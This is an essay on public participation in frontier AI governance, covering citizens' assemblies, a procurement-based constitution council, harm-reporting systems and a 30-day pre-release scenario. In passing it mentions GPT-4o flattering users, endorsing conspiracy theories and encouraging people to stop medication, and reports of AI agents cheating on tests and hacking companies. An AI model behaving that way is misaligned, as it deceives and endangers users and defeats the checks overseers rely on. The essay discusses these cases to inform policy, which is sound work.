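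### A global assembly as a witness

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly. He promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company's systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that this agreement can't end the race by itself, because each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

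They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. In AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead one company or country gains by racing ahead.

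In a stag hunt, distrust can prevent a slowdown that every lab would prefer. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab gets 3 if all the labs slow down, 2 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while another lab races. A lab that thinks all the others will slow down with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from joining them and 2 from racing, so it should join only if *p* is above two-thirds. With five labs, each might be 90% sure of each of the other four. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so every lab races. If each were 95% sure, the chance would be about 81% and they would all slow down. Someone who could make the labs slightly more confident in one another might therefore change the outcome.

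Trust helps only if the labs value a shared slowdown more than racing alone. Otherwise, a lab would race even if it trusted its rivals completely. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead "that might ruin everyone". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model, in which a moratorium serves a country's interests if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. It adds that governments act on the harm they perceive. A witness would therefore do little to restrain a government or company that considered the danger small.

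Landemore and Tang want both verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators could provide the verification, but a rival has little reason to trust them if the labs hire them and also write the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier labs and national governments.

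An assembly could choose thresholds that no lab had written, which would remove one reason for distrust. But its members couldn't inspect a model themselves, so a rival government that distrusted the evaluators would have little more reason to trust an assembly that relied on them. A team of inspectors from competing countries might reassure governments more. An assembly with Chinese members would also need the Chinese government to let organisers choose them by lot and let them speak freely, which is hard to imagine at present.

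### A consultation in three tiers

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published the month before, proposed a faster way to start. In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world questions such as who should govern AI and what it should "never be allowed to do". ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people a month. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI that showed where regions disagreed.

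In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online and correct it, with AI systems as facilitators. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the global assembly, partly so that companies don't keep control of a process they started. If time ran out before the later tiers were finished, the world would still have the first draft.

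Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in that draft, since chatbot users don't represent humanity and the AI models that summarise their answers have leanings of their own. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. She proposes that several models debate the text, so that there is a record of the positions they abandon, although a few companies would still control all the models.

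Her defence of the unrepresentative first tier is less convincing. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected this without starting again. The correction often took more than a century, which is a poor precedent for a technology she thinks leaves too little time for ordinary deliberation.

Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final document would be a standard that campaigners and governments could cite but no court could enforce. Landemore adds that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or to chips. But the document couldn't impose those penalties itself, and governments that agreed on them would already have solved much of the problem. Regulators deciding on a release would also need more detail than such a document is likely to contain. Even if almost everyone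 agreed that AI should never help attack a hospital, regulators would still need to know how reliable a model's safeguards must be.

Organising global assemblies has taken time. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign the assembly supports, was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

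### A council that works through government purchasing

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes giving citizens influence over AI models through government purchasing. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot for two-year terms, would select three constitutions for AI models after a three-month briefing. AI companies and research organisations could submit candidates, as could any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three selected constitutions.

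The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would examine the candidates for gaps and risks. It could also recall the council early if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Companies could refuse to follow any of the constitutions but would give up the contracts. Frazier expects few to refuse and thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that met the government's standard.

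Asking council members to select a constitution rather than write one is sensible, because 100 people would struggle to agree on a long technical document. But allowing three winners weakens the council. If two constitutions were strict and one was lenient, every company could choose the lenient one, and the other two would have no effect.

The council would govern how models behave, not whether companies release them, but the government could use the same method for release. Members could choose a standard that required outside testing and early access for hospitals, and agencies could refuse to buy from a company that had released any model without meeting the standard. This would pressure companies that sell to the government, but not a company that published a model's weights and wanted no federal contracts.

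### Values beforehand, review afterwards

Citizens' assemblies may be more useful if they don't have to meet during a crisis. Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) argues that an assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing, after a crisis, whether institutions acted properly. It is badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should choose the response within limits that an assembly has helped to set in advance.

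The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a useful test of this division. An assembly could not have determined within days whether the reported jailbreak was serious. But a year earlier, it could have recommended how serious a weakness must be before the government may withdraw a model, and how soon officials must explain the decision. Afterwards, it could have examined whether the government had followed those rules. Reviewers would have to guard against hindsight, since people who know that no disaster happened may too easily conclude that the order was unnecessary.

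Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, similarly wants the public to set values and priorities while experts put them into practice and handle matters such as national security. One Project's *How to Make AI* would give assemblies more power by letting them set binding safety limits and deployment standards for experts to implement. It cites the French citizens' convention on climate as a precedent for binding recommendations, but the French government rejected or altered most of the convention's proposals. An assembly's limits would bind an AI company only if a law or contract required the company to follow them.

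### Reports of harm after release

People can also judge a model after experiencing its effects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it was agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the complaints worked only because the problem was so common and easy to make fun of that it spread on social media.

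Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system in which people affected by a model report their experiences to an administrator, which could be the company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The administrator looks for patterns in the reports and acts when they point to a serious problem. An American reporting system for vaccines works similarly, with officials investigating when reports of a side effect are unusually frequent. Dai and colleagues imagine that reports of dangerous flattery by ChatGPT could lead OpenAI to return to the previous version.

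If a company promised in advance to suspend a model when reports of harm passed a certain level, its users would have a way to withdraw their consent to the release. The level would have to account for the number of users. A model with 100 million users and 300 reports of a harm in a week has 3 reports per million users, while one with a million users and 30 reports has 30 per million. The second model deserves attention first, despite having far fewer reports.

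Campaigners or competitors could send false reports, as happened with comments on net neutrality, so the administrator should check conversation records before it acts. A bigger weakness is that victims of misuse often won't know that AI was involved. A patient whose operation is cancelled after a cyberattack can't name the model the attackers used. Reports also come too late once a company has openly released a model's weights, because it can't recall them.

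### Speed, secrets and borders

Companies can now collect opinions quickly. According to Landemore, Anthropic's interviews with about 81,000 Claude users took a week. People need longer to learn about the issues and debate them, so the most practical answer to the objection about speed is to hold most of the deliberation before a model is ready.

If an assembly meets early, politicians may go on citing its conclusions long after the evidence has changed. A commenter on *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as important and climate change as a long-term problem. An assembly on AI should therefore set an end date for its recommendations and name the kinds of discovery that would require it to meet again.

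Some test results will have to remain secret, because they could help someone build a weapon. In American criminal trials that involve classified evidence, a judge can approve an unclassified summary for the jury. An independent evaluator could prepare a similar summary for a citizens' panel, and a second evaluator could check that it was fair. The panel would learn how often a model had succeeded at a dangerous task, but not how it had done so. Panel members would learn less than they would from the full results, but most of them couldn't have interpreted those anyway.

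A national panel has no authority abroad, and governments are forming separate groups. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that China and 28 other countries created a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, while the United States was relying on executive power and proposals from AI companies. The lack of authority abroad seriously limits any national rule about open weights, since a model released in one permissive country can spread everywhere. But it limits expert regulators just as much, so it is no reason to exclude the public in particular.

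A frontier AI company could easily afford a national panel. Paying 100 people $300 a day for ten days would cost $300,000, and staff, travel and expert witnesses could multiply that several times. A global assembly would cost more because it needs interpreters and far more travel. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a cheaper option, a body that would pay existing assemblies to consider questions about AI. For example, a standing assembly on climate could discuss AI's environmental impact.

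### Capture and competition

Industry could influence a public process through the roles that some proposals give it. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would prepare the council's training, and AI companies could submit constitutions for it to choose from. In Landemore's plan, the companies' own chatbots would ask the first questions. Organisers could reduce this influence by giving critics an equal share of the briefing and publishing every rejected draft.

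Short terms and random selection also make lobbying harder. If a panel has 50 known members, a lobbyist needs to win over 26 of them. If organisers instead train 500 people and draw 50 by lot for each release, the lobbyist would have to persuade more than 250 in advance to be likely to get a majority. Training more people costs more, but the members would also have less reason to see themselves as professional politicians.

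A temporary panel can't monitor a company after the panel disbands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have focused too much on random selection and deliberation and should look more at the lasting publics that democracy depends on. Patients' groups and trade unions, for example, can notice if a company drops a condition two years after accepting it. But they don't represent the whole population, so they are better suited to monitoring companies than to making decisions.

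Competition is the hardest practical problem. A company that voluntarily waits 60 days after a public recommendation may lose customers to a competitor that never consulted the public. If the panel works while the government is testing the model, the consultation adds no delay, but any delay the panel recommends would still be expensive. A rule that covered every company in a large market would remove much of this disadvantage. It wouldn't stop foreign developers from gaining an advantage in other markets, so companies could accept long delays more easily if other countries imposed similar ones.

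### Thirty days before a release

Suppose a lab has finished a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It gives the model to government testers on day 1 and wants to make it available to everyone on day 31. (Under the American order of June 2026, the testing period of up to 30 days comes before release to trusted partners, so the public could have longer before a general release.)

A polling firm could interview 1,000 people on days 3 and 4 and report the results within a week. The testers wouldn't have finished by the time of the interviews, so the firm would have to ask a conditional question. If tests showed that the safeguards stopped almost all misuse, would people prefer a general release at once, a release after hospitals had used the model for 60 days, or no release? The lab would learn whether most people minded waiting, but not whether the safeguards were good enough.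 *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) says that polls about AI regulation provide "only broad indicators" of how people judge proposals.

**A standing panel** of 100 already trained people could contribute more. On day 2, the lab and the testers would describe the model, and the members would suggest harms to look for. A hospital worker on the panel might point out that some equipment takes months to update, and the testers would still have four weeks to examine the risk to it. On day 20, the panel would receive a summary of the results so far. It would meet the following weekend, publish its opinion by day 25, and give the lab five days to reply in writing.

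That schedule is tight but possible. The panel's opinion would be most useful on conditions such as who gets access first. If the testers found something alarming on day 28, the panel would have no time to consider it, so the rules should let the testers extend the deadline.

**An assembly that met a year earlier** would not have to do anything during the 30 days. Suppose it had set a limit: no release may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people. It had also required that the whole plausible range of the testers' estimate fall below the limit, and a regulator had adopted both rules. The testers then produce these invented estimates:

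| Form of release | Plausible range of added risk per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 1 to 4 in 10,000 | No |
| General access with safeguards | 0.2 to 1.5 in 10,000 | No |
| Hospitals first, general access after 60 days | 0.1 to 0.7 in 10,000 | Yes |

The assembly would have shaped the outcome without knowing anything about this model. Its rule about uncertainty matters as much as the limit, because general access might have passed if the testers had needed only a best estimate. In practice, testers can't yet put reliable numbers on risks like these, so the assembly might have to use a cruder standard, such as how often the safeguards must block an attack on a simulated hospital network. Neither kind of limit would cover a danger that nobody had thought of a year earlier, but a standing panel could help with that.

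**A binding vote** could not take place in time. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and even for ordinary federal elections, states must send requested ballots to overseas voters at least 45 days beforehand. The lab could hold an online vote of its users within the 30 days, but they would vote before the final test results were out, and everyone else would be excluded. Facebook's experience suggests very few users would take part. A vote would be more useful a year or two earlier, when citizens could approve or reject the assembly's limit as a general rule.

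### Leaving it to experts and elected governments

Even if a public process could work in 30 days, it might be unnecessary. A legislature could write safety standards for AI models and create an agency of independent experts to apply them. Voters would control the agency through the politicians who oversee it, as they do with the regulators of medicines and aircraft.

The drug thalidomide is one of the best examples in favour of this system. Tegmark used it in his debate with Ball, but he wrongly said that more than 100,000 American babies were born without arms or legs. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it. She needed expertise and the legal power to refuse a company, and a citizens' assembly would probably have added nothing to her decision.

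Experts can also regulate a technology that nobody can prove safe. In his debate with Tegmark, Ball pointed out that aviation regulators check that a plane's parts meet technical standards and that its manufacturer manages risk properly, without requiring proof that the plane will never crash. An AI agency could likewise inspect a model's safeguards, the protection of its weights and the developer's plans for withdrawing it.

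Elected politicians are also easier to hold to account than people chosen by lot. If an agency approves a model that causes a disaster, voters can remove the politicians who appointed its leaders, but they can't vote out a panel that has already disbanded. Some politicians are already acting. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

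The federal government has been slower. In June, Frazier wrote that Congress had passed no legislation in response to the cybersecurity risks that Anthropic's Mythos model had revealed. The case for leaving releases to experts is strong only where elected politicians have written the standards. The same is true of Himmelreich's objection that public participation duplicates existing institutions.

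Expert agencies can also involve the public in their work. Many of the FDA's advisory committees include a consumer representative, and the agency's rules require time for the public to speak at committee meetings. An AI regulator that copied the FDA would give the public a small formal role from the start.
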